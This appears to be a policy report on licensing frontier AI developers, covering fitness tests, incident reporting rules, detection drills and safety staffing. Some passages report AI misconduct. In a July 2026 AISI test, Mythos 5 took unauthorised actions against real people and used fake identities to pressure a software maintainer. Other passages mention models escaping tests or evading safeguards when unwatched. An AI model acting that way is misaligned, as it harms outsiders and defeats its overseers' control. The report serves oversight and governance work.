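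The statute must also say how sure officials have to be. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm before a court upheld an emergency order. In American law, this usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be less than it takes to show that the conclusion is more likely true than false. That standard suits a temporary order in a crisis, but officials who refuse a licence for past misconduct should have to show that the misconduct more likely than not happened. A finding of deliberate lying could end a company, so legislators might require clear and convincing evidence for it.

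Before refusing a licence, officials should send the developer the allegation and the evidence, give it perhaps 30 days to answer, and publish their reasons. The developer could then appeal to a court, which would also have to meet a deadline. In the meantime, the developer could keep any existing licence under closer inspection. If officials thought the danger was too urgent to wait, they could use a process like ARI's, in which an emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

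Suppose two developers report that a model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁶. One finds its mistake and corrects it, while the other knew the true figure when it filed. Under the draft, only the second developer's report is a disqualifying event. ARI would similarly protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer just for a truthful disclosure. The conduct disclosed could still have consequences, because otherwise a developer could escape any charge by confessing.

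Checking convictions, court judgments and past licences costs little, but a contested case costs far more because investigators have to read internal messages and establish what particular people knew.

### When developers revise their promises

The draft list omits broken safety promises, although breaking one may seem an obvious sign of unfitness. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that over two years Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each "walked back or worked around" their own commitments. Officials would struggle to score these episodes, as the details show.

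In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It said it would still delay development if it believed it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

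Anthropic announced the change publicly, and its policy had always allowed for revision, so a lenient official would conclude that it broke no promise. A stricter official could reply that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are unlikely to pause. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the official thinks the promise was for.

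In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

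Google had promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without one, explaining that the release was experimental, and published a report some weeks later.

An official who counted every weakened promise would mark down Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting only broken promises, as worded at the time, would clear Anthropic, but the official would have to interpret OpenAI's clause and decide what Google meant by a release. Both methods would give a perfect score to a developer that had never promised anything, so companies would soon learn to promise less.

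ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards that never fall below the previous level of safety. Developers could then revise their own policies without weakening what the law requires. But ARI also wants regulators to draw on developers' published commitments when updating the standards, so a company that volunteers a stronger measure might later have to keep it. Some companies would welcome that, since the rule would bind their competitors too, but others might avoid publishing their best practices.

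A licence can make a developer's promises easier to judge by holding it to a fixed text. The developer would file its commitments with its application and follow that version until officials approved a change. Officials would score only departures from the filed version, and a developer that found a clause ambiguous would have to ask about it before release.

### What a clean record proves

A developer may also point to its record as a reason to grant a licence. The arithmetic is the same as for staged attacks on a developer's security. If every release independently has the same probability p of causing a serious incident, the highest rate still compatible with 20 clean releases at 95% confidence comes from:

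(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

After 20 releases without a serious incident, the true rate could still be about 14%, or one release in seven. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 releases without a serious incident, or 25 years at one release a month. If the incident is an epidemic, even 1% is far too high.

A developer's clean record is weak evidence that its next model will be safe, because that model may have abilities that none of the earlier ones had. For example, 20 harmless chatbots are weak evidence about the safety of a system that can run a laboratory. A clean record may also mean that the developer failed to notice its incidents.

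Records are better for comparing developers. A company with a 1% chance of an incident per release has an 82% chance of completing 20 releases without one, while a company with a 10% chance per release has a 12% chance. A clean record is therefore moderate evidence that a company is one of the safer ones. The same figures are a reason not to revoke a licence after a single incident, since the safer company would have an 18% chance of losing its licence within 20 releases.

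Officials could learn faster from smaller failures, which happen more often. If one developer files 3 of 200 reports late and another files 30 of 200 late, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. But nobody has shown that developers who file late are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Small failures therefore give officials fair reason to inspect a company more often but little reason to shut it down.

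### Developers with no record

For a company that has never released a model, the calculation gives no upper limit on the incident rate. If a licence required a good record, no new company could qualify, and established developers would have a permanent advantage. Their records do not justify that advantage, because 20 releases without an incident are compatible with a high incident rate.

Officials can instead examine the people who run a developer. The FCA expects financial firms to contact a candidate's previous employers, and an AI regulator could ask who ran safety and security at the founders' earlier companies. This also makes it harder for executives to escape a bad record by closing one company and opening another. The FCA asks whether a person has been involved with a business that lost its licence. Under the draft rule, a disqualifying event at one company could still count against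 the executives who approved it when they move to another, but not against every engineer who worked at the first.

A new developer could receive a provisional licence, perhaps for two years, with more frequent inspections and a limit on how many customers may use its model. That would slow its growth, and investors might prefer to fund a rival with a full licence. Officials could reduce this disadvantage by applying the same inspections and customer limits to established developers when they release a model with substantially new abilities, since their track records are also of little use in judging such a model.

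### Punishing critics and protecting favourites

A fitness test also gives officials a way to hurt companies they dislike. In September 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its television licences. Within months, challengers, some with ties to Nixon, contested the licences of the Post's Florida stations. The Post kept its licences after an expensive legal fight.

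AI companies have similar reasons to worry. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand for the time being. A licensing authority that could refuse any developer of bad character could have denied Anthropic a licence without calling it a security risk.

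Listing the disqualifying events narrows officials' discretion but does not remove it, because they still choose whom to investigate. Anyone who reads enough of a large company's emails will probably find a statement that looks false. The statute could require every developer to be examined on the same schedule and have auditors choose filings at random. It could also forbid officials to consider a company's political views or its criticism of the government.

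Favouritism is harder to detect, since a company that receives lenient treatment will not appeal. Officials could accept a friendly developer's reforms as sincere and dismiss a critic's as cosmetic. They should therefore have to publish their reasons both for clearing a developer of a listed event and for refusing a licence, and outsiders should be able to challenge either decision. The citizens' group in Texas lost its case, but it could cross-examine witnesses, and the board had to explain in writing why it trusted the company.

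## Testing whether a developer can detect and report incidents

A developer can report only the incidents it notices. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that keeps no record of what its models do may never discover an incident, and would then not break the rule by failing to report it.

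A licence condition can require developers to prove beforehand that they can detect an incident, recognise that it is reportable and tell officials in time. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to incidents, but sets no standard for how well they must do it. It also allows fines only against large developers, so Alder, the invented laboratory with no revenue, would have to report incidents but could not be fined for failing to do so. New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. A licensing authority could instead suspend Alder's licence for failing to report.

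### What an inspector would check

An inspector would start with the logs, which should record what each model wrote, which tools it used and which outside computers it contacted. The inspector could pick jobs at random from the developer's computing records and ask for the log of each one.

The sample has to include internal use and training runs, because a developer may monitor its customers closely but barely monitor its own research. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to them.

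The developer should also name a person, and a deputy, to decide whether an event is reportable. Neither should need approval from colleagues whose product launch might suffer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to give officials three contacts, but those people only have to receive inquiries. An inspector could call the deputy on a Sunday, describe an invented incident and ask what happens next.

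Staff need to be able to raise concerns without their managers blocking them. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. The channel is only for employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of incidents. An engineer who notices something odd in a training run may not qualify, so a licence should require developers to open the channel to all staff and contractors.

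Finally, the developer has to preserve evidence, because it may not know what to look for until later. After several Claude models reached the internet from misconfigured tests, Anthropic was able to search for similar cases because it had kept the transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

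Storing logs costs much less than having a model read them. Suppose a developer's models process a trillion tokens a day inside the company. At four bytes per token, a year of logs would take up about 1.5 petabytes and cost roughly $30,000 a month to store, at $20 per terabyte per month. Having another model read everything at ten cents per million tokens would cost $100,000 a day. A simple first scan that passed on only 1% of the logs would cut that model's cost to $1,000 a day, but the developer would miss anything the scan overlooked.

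### What counts, and how soon

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

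Under these definitions, if a foreign state stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for weight theft and loss of control. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also covers near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from causing serious harm.

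| Rule | Status in December 2026 | First report due | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery | Yes, except for deception of the developer |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 72 hours | Only for the catastrophic-harm category |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Usually |
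| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days after knowledge or reasonable belief | No |

The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York both require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

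The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose a developer's engineers have enough facts on 2 March to believe that an incident has occurred, but a company committee does not confirm it until 20 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours would start on 2 March, because a developer cannot wait for a formal determination once it has grounds for a reasonable belief. A licence should copy New York's wording.

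A first report written on a short deadline will contain little. California and New York let developers amend their reports, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would require follow-up reports as new information emerged. A drafter could ask for a few lines within 72 hours and a full account within a month, so that engineers don't have to write a long document while they are still containing the problem.

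### The July 2026 test under each rule

In July 2026 AISI gave seven AI models a hacking challenge, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

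The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It published an account of the test and said it would ask METR to review it.

The four main rules place reporting duties on developers, so none of them would have required AISI to report anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had to rely on AISI to tell them what their models had done. Suppose Anthropic learned of the event at noon on 29 July, and the event was reportable under each rule. Anthropic would have had until 13 August to report it under SB 53, and until 3 August under the Code if it counted as a cybersecurity breach. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, had they been in force, would have required a report by noon on 1 August.

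The incident would probably not have been reportable in California. Nobody was hurt and nobody accessed the weights. Mythos 5 deceived strangers, but the fourth category of reportable incident applies only when a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the result would be the same there.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because the July text does not define loss of control. An official could say that AISI lost control of Mythos 5, which had acted outside its permitted task for up to three days while nobody was watching. Anthropic could reply that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose and was able to stop it at once. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and calls for Congress to make that explicit. But Mythos 5 never broke out, so that definition would not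 cover it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack. That language could have the same problem. A better definition would cover any model that takes a seriously harmful action outside its authorised task, whether or not it escaped first.

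Under the Code, Anthropic could fairly argue that a failed attempt is not a serious incident. Of the five, only the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have covered the event. Its near-miss clause applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and only an outsider's conduct prevented it, and here a maintainer rejected the code. AISI thought several cases came close to succeeding.

Broad definitions can also produce too many reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers any sign that a model is trying to get around a safeguard, unless the behaviour came from a test designed to elicit it and does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. If models attempt 10 million training tasks a day and try to get around a safeguard in one of every 100,000, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day. Officials could ask for weekly totals of minor attempts and separate reports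 only for actions that affect someone outside the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats this sorting as one of the choices California must make in implementing SB 53.

AISI had no duty to report, so a licence could also require that the developer's contracts oblige outside evaluators to report any unauthorised action to the developer within 24 hours and to keep the logs.

### Scoring a drill

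Inspectors can measure detection by staging incidents. They could run a script that imitates a model making a forbidden connection during training, copy a dummy file of weights, or ask an employee to send a worrying message through the staff channel. They would record whether the developer noticed, how it classified the event and when its report arrived. They should also stage some harmless but unusual events, so that a developer can't pass by reporting everything.

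Suppose a developer detects 18 of 20 planted incidents. Its observed rate is 90%, but its true rate p could be much lower or somewhat higher. A 95% interval ends where the observed result becomes too unlikely in either direction:

P(18 or more detected, if p = 0.683) ≈ 0.025

P(18 or fewer detected, if p = 0.988) ≈ 0.025

The result is therefore consistent with a true rate of roughly 68% to 99%. A pass mark of 18 would pass a developer with a true rate of 95% about 92% of the time, but also one with a true rate of 80% about 21% of the time. As with staged attacks, inspectors need 29 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, or 46 drills if they allow one failure. Forty-six drills is about one a week for a year, which a large developer could manage.

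After detecting an incident, the developer also has to classify it correctly and report it on time. If it classified 15 of its 18 detected incidents correctly and reported 14 of those on time, it handled 70% of the original 20 properly, with an interval of 46% to 88%. Scoring each step separately shows whether the developer needs better monitoring or a quicker decision-maker. Inspectors should also time the detection. AISI noticed what happened in its July test, but not soon enough to pass a drill with a 24-hour limit.

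A developer could cheat by learning the drill schedule and putting extra staff on duty. Inspectors can prevent this by spreading the drills over the year and telling only one or two people in the company, who must keep quiet until the report is in. Staff might dismiss a real emergency as another drill, so the rules should require them to treat every event as real until they have reported it.

Passing a drill is limited evidence that a developer would detect a real incident. Inspectors can plant only incidents they can imagine, a weakness drills share with capability tests, and a script that makes a forbidden connection does not conceal it as a capable model might. But a drill measures detection directly, whereas capability test results have to be used to predict what a model will do later. A developer that misses a crude planted incident would very likely miss a similar real one, so officials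 can act on a failed drill without further validation.

### Why better detection can look worse

Suppose one invented developer, Cedar, has 10 incidents in a year and detects and reports nine, while another, Birch, has 20 and detects and reports four. If officials only count reports, Cedar will look more than twice as dangerous as Birch despite having half as many incidents, and it will learn that its monitoring hurt its standing with officials.

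Drill results can partly correct this. If Cedar detected 18 of 20 planted incidents and Birch detected four, officials could divide each company's reports by its detection rate and estimate totals of 10 incidents at Cedar and 20 at Birch. But Birch's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so its four reports could represent anything from 9 to 70 incidents. Officials would know that Birch's low count was weak evidence that it had few incidents, though they could not be sure that it had more than Cedar.

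American aviation faced the same ambiguity. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, reported errors by air traffic controllers rose by 53%. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed the rise to a new programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. The Transportation Department's inspector general was not convinced, because errors had also risen by 39% at centres where automatic equipment had been detecting them for years. Without that equipment, nobody could have told whether controllers were making more errors or just reporting more of them. Automatic logs that staff cannot switch off could make the same distinction possible for AI incidents.

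Nuclear power offers worse examples. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place at the Shika plant in Japan, and a reactor that was supposed to be shut down sustained a chain reaction for about 15 minutes. The operator, Hokuriku Electric, was about to start building a second reactor there. It hid the accident until 2007, after the government had ordered power companies to review their records. Tokyo Electric then disclosed that something similar had probably happened at Fukushima in 1978. If Tokyo Electric had reported it then, the staff at Shika might have known about the danger. These cases show that a company can keep a serious accident secret for decades, even in an industry with resident regulators and strict reporting rules. They don't show how common concealment is, because we only learn about the attempts that fail.

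For AI, a fall in reports could also mean that models have learned to misbehave less visibly. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer can stop escapes by making a model that has no goal of escaping, or by accidentally training it to try only when nobody is watching. Both would reduce the number of reports, so a licensing authority should never reward a low count by itself.

### Protecting those who report

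A pilot who makes an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits such arrangements with helping to make commercial flying very safe, though better aircraft and training have surely also contributed.

An AI regulator could not copy the anonymity, because so few companies build frontier models that a description of an incident would often reveal which one was responsible. The AI Incident Reporting Act instead restricts how a report may be used. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting rule. They could also punish the underlying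 conduct if they proved it from independent evidence.

That protection would be a serious problem for a licensing authority. If a developer reported that it had switched off monitoring to save money, officials might be unable to cite the report when tightening the developer's licence. The developer could also argue that any later investigation had started from protected information.

A licence could protect developers from fines for honest mistakes that they report on time, while leaving officials free to order repairs, add monitoring or restrict the model. Developers would still have some reason to hide incidents, because a restriction on a popular model could cost far more than a fine. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report, $1 million per violation, may be too small to remove that incentive. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per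 violation per day, so a developer that hid an incident for 60 days past the deadline could owe $60 million.

Employees who report incidents need separate protection, since a company that wants to hide something will not report itself. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections will sometimes make it harder to dismiss a bad employee who has made a complaint, and they may expose trade secrets to more people. They are common in frontier AI rules, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found none in the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act's July text has none either, although it would let members of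 the public submit reports.

California and New York also protect developers by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws. This makes developers more willing to share technical details but prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat similar incidents alike. The two states will publish only anonymised totals. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, so California's total could leave out both the July test and the Hugging Face hack. Officials could instead publish a short account of each incident once the developer has fixed the weakness, so that other developers can check their own systems for it.

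## Requiring safety staff

A developer passes a drill only if somebody notices the alarm and can act on it. A licence can require such people directly. It could name posts the developer must fill, set a minimum number of qualified people on duty, or reserve a share of staff, money or compute for safety work. The drafts below show one version of each, with illustrative numbers.

| Form | Draft condition | What an inspector would check |
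|---|---|---|
| Named posts | The developer must employ a full-time head of safety who can stop any training run, internal use or release without anyone's consent. | The person's contract, who sets their pay, what happened after past objections, and whether the stop works |
| People on duty | Whenever a covered model is training or working as an agent, at least two qualified people must be on duty and able to stop it within 15 minutes. | Rosters compared with login records, training files, and an unannounced call at night |
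| Share of resources | The developer must make at least 10% of its research compute available for safety research each quarter. | Job logs, refused requests, and a random sample of the projects that the developer counts as safety |

### Management posts at an airline

American airlines must fill five management posts with qualified, full-time people, according to eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*. The posts are director of safety, director of operations, director of maintenance, chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may approve a different set of posts.

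Most of these positions require specific experience. A director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have at least three years' recent experience of managing flight operations, according to a summary of the rule by the Allied Pilots Association, a union. Officials check candidates' résumés and references, according to the FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*. The director of safety must have suitable training, experience and expertise, but the law sets no minimum number of years.

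An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with every safety post, because AI has no equivalent of a pilot's certificate. A developer could comply on paper by giving a product manager the title "head of safety". The statute should therefore define the post by its powers and bar its holder from running product launches or capabilities research. Officials could assess the holder's honesty and competence as they would any other senior manager's.

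Charter and commuter operators must fill only three management posts, and none of them is a director of safety (CustomsMobile's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* reproduces the rule). That makes sense when a smaller company flies smaller aircraft. But a small AI laboratory such as Alder, the invented developer with no revenue, could have a model as dangerous as a large company's, so its size should not exempt it from the requirement.

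### Licensed operators at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, adopted minimum numbers of operators per shift in July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), distinguishes operators from senior operators, who direct them. The minimum depends on how many reactors a site has, how many are running and how many control rooms they use. These are the eCFR figures for sites with one or two reactors:

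| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior, 1 operator | 1 senior, 2 operators | 1 senior, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior, 2 operators | 2 senior, 3 operators | 2 senior, 3 operators |
| Two | Not applicable | 2 senior, 3 operators | 3 senior, 4 operators |

While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in its control room and another licensed person must be at its controls. Whoever supervises refuelling must not have other duties at the same time. At one plant, whose staffing table the NRC has published, a senior operator may fill a junior post, but the number of people on shift must stay the same.

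A plant with one running reactor needs four licensed people on shift around the clock. That is 672 hours of work a week, so the plant needs at least 17 licensed people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and training. The draft AI condition would keep two people on duty around the clock, which takes at least nine. Even at $500,000 a year each, nine people would cost $4.5 million a year, a small expense for a company that spends billions on development.

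The eCFR requires everyone who works a reactor's controls, or directs those who do, to hold a personal licence. The written examination for senior operators covers the knowledge and skills identified in an analysis of their duties, using sources such as the plant's procedures and its reports of past events (CustomsMobile's *Written examination*). The eCFR also requires operators who have worked too few shifts to complete at least 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties.

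A similar examination could work for AI staff on duty, because their tasks are concrete. They have to read an alert, decide whether an event is reportable and stop a job. They could take the examination on the developer's own systems and repeat it whenever those systems change substantially. Safety researchers would be much harder to examine, since nobody has a test that predicts who will find a good way to control a new model.

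### How newer reactors get different numbers

The 1983 table suits large reactors of familiar types. A developer of a new design can ask for an exemption, as described in the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, or apply under a newer set of rules called Part 53. If a plant relies on operators' actions to control an accident, the Part 53 applicant must propose its own staff numbers, posts and qualifications, and support them with human factors analysis, which studies how much work people can do reliably and where they make mistakes (eCFR). Plants that can control accidents without operators' actions may use operators with a more general kind of licence. The NRC also expects applicants to explain how staff on shift will get engineering advice if something happens that their training did not cover.

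Because AI developers' systems differ, a staffing plan of this kind would probably work better than a fixed table. Anthropic's figures give a rough example. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A billion decisions spread over a month would mean about 29 blocked actions an hour. If a person took five minutes to check each one, the checks would take 145 minutes every hour, so the company would need three people on duty.

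The minimum of three is therefore not entirely arbitrary, but it depends on allowing five minutes per check and on assuming that people should check every blocked action. A developer that wanted fewer staff could argue that two minutes was enough, or that people need to see only the worst cases. Officials could test such claims by planting incidents in a normal shift and counting how many the staff caught.

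### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve resources for safety was voluntary. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

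About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI later said it had promised the compute to safety work in general, not to that team.

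The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One person, whose account Quartz relayed, said it was unclear whether the team would get 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only compute "secured by then". If a developer promises 20% of the 100,000 chips it has today and owns a million two years later, it can keep its promise with 2% of them. A licence condition should therefore apply to the compute a developer uses each quarter and define which teams and projects count.

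### What a reserved share would measure

Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Outside auditors would still need to check how a company classifies its computing jobs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

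Work is harder to classify under a required minimum share of safety research than under a cap on capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capabilities research, since they consider it worse to miss capabilities research than to include too much. If safety and capabilities work proved too hard to tell apart, they would consider ending the exemption for narrow safety work. A cap could still work without that exemption, but a minimum share requires someone to decide what counts as safety research.

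Dean and Larsen would combine the two by moving compute out of capabilities research. In their example, research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% of a company's compute to 11%. The extra compute may not improve safety much. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not show how much effort goes into it. A developer required to use 10% of its compute for safety could comply by running an old safety test thousands of times.

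The draft condition requires the developer to offer the compute but does not require that it be used. Safety researchers would get what they asked for, up to 10%, and other teams could use the rest. The inspector would review refused requests, because such refusals are reportedly how OpenAI's promise failed. A developer could still hire researchers who never ask for much, so the condition works best alongside a head of safety who can make requests for the whole company.

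A minimum share of safety staff would be easier to measure, but officials would have little to compare it with, because the leading developers do not publish counts of their safety staff using a common definition. Most of the public information is about departures. Fortune (2024), for example, named ten people, including Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI as its group of long-term safety researchers shrank. No one has shown that developers with a larger share of safety staff have fewer serious incidents, so critics could object that a required ratio is only weakly linked to harm.

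### When AI agents do the research

By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least collaborating on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家 reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result. The exact percentages therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own share of the work, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a change in six months.

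METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Suppose a licence requires 10% of a developer's research staff to work on safety, and a developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety. The developer then adds AI agents that do as much work as another 9,000 people, all on capabilities. It still meets the requirement, but its safety staff now do only 1% of the research. Safety's share of compute would reflect at least some of this change, because the agents run on chips. Counting agents as staff would not help much, since a developer can start or stop thousands of them in minutes.

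A developer could satisfy a rule that requires two qualified people on duty whether its staff read every flagged transcript or only a small fraction of them. Anthropic's system for reviewing completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach human reviewers. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 16,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for over 400 reviewers. Reading the 50 would take one person about a day.

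A licence could instead specify what people must review. Staff might have to read every high-priority case and a random sample of the cases the AI reviewer dismissed. If they read 300 dismissed transcripts and find no serious problem, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain one. That could still be up to 1,000 of the 100,000, so the sample would expose an AI reviewer that often misses serious problems but could miss rare, well-hidden misconduct.

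### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff are of little use if they fear being fired for doing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

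The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

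Outsiders cannot settle this from the public accounts. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a vague policy against people it finds inconvenient. A licensing authority could have read the messages and the policy, but it would also have needed a rule to apply. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who report concerns to officials or to people inside the company with the power to act, so it would probably not cover a technical conversation with METR.

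A licence could prevent some of these disputes by requiring a written list of what safety staff may share with approved outside auditors. Staff who kept to the list would be protected from punishment. The list would have to cover unfinished findings as well as finished reports, because an auditor investigating an incident needs to know what staff suspect.

### Authority to stop, and protection for using it

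Nuclear rules give authority to particular posts. In an emergency, a plant licensed under Part 53 may depart from the terms of its licence to protect the public, but only if a senior operator or a generally licensed operator approves (eCFR). The older rules also call for quality assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety (eCFR). Someone inspecting an AI developer could check for that independence by asking whether the head of safety's bonus depends on launch dates, and whether the person who sets the bonus also runs the product.

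The most useful authority for AI safety staff is the power to stop a job first and explain afterwards. Stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for 12 hours costs about $2.4 million if each chip is worth $2 an hour. If 19 of every 20 stops prove unnecessary, each useful one costs $48 million. To limit the cost, a stop by someone on duty could lapse after 12 hours unless the head of safety extended it. Only the board could overrule the head of safety, and it would have to send the regulator its reasons before the job restarted. The developer would still need automatic monitors, because people are too slow to catch an agent that can do damage in seconds.

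Staff with stop authority also need protection from dismissal. European data protection law already forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job. An AI licence could go further and require a developer to give the regulator written reasons 30 days before dismissing or demoting any of these staff. If the developer suspected a leak, it could suspend the person's access at once, on full pay. The notice period would sometimes keep a bad employee on the payroll for an extra month, and the rule would not protect researchers like Korbak unless the licence extended it to staff who deal with outside evaluators.

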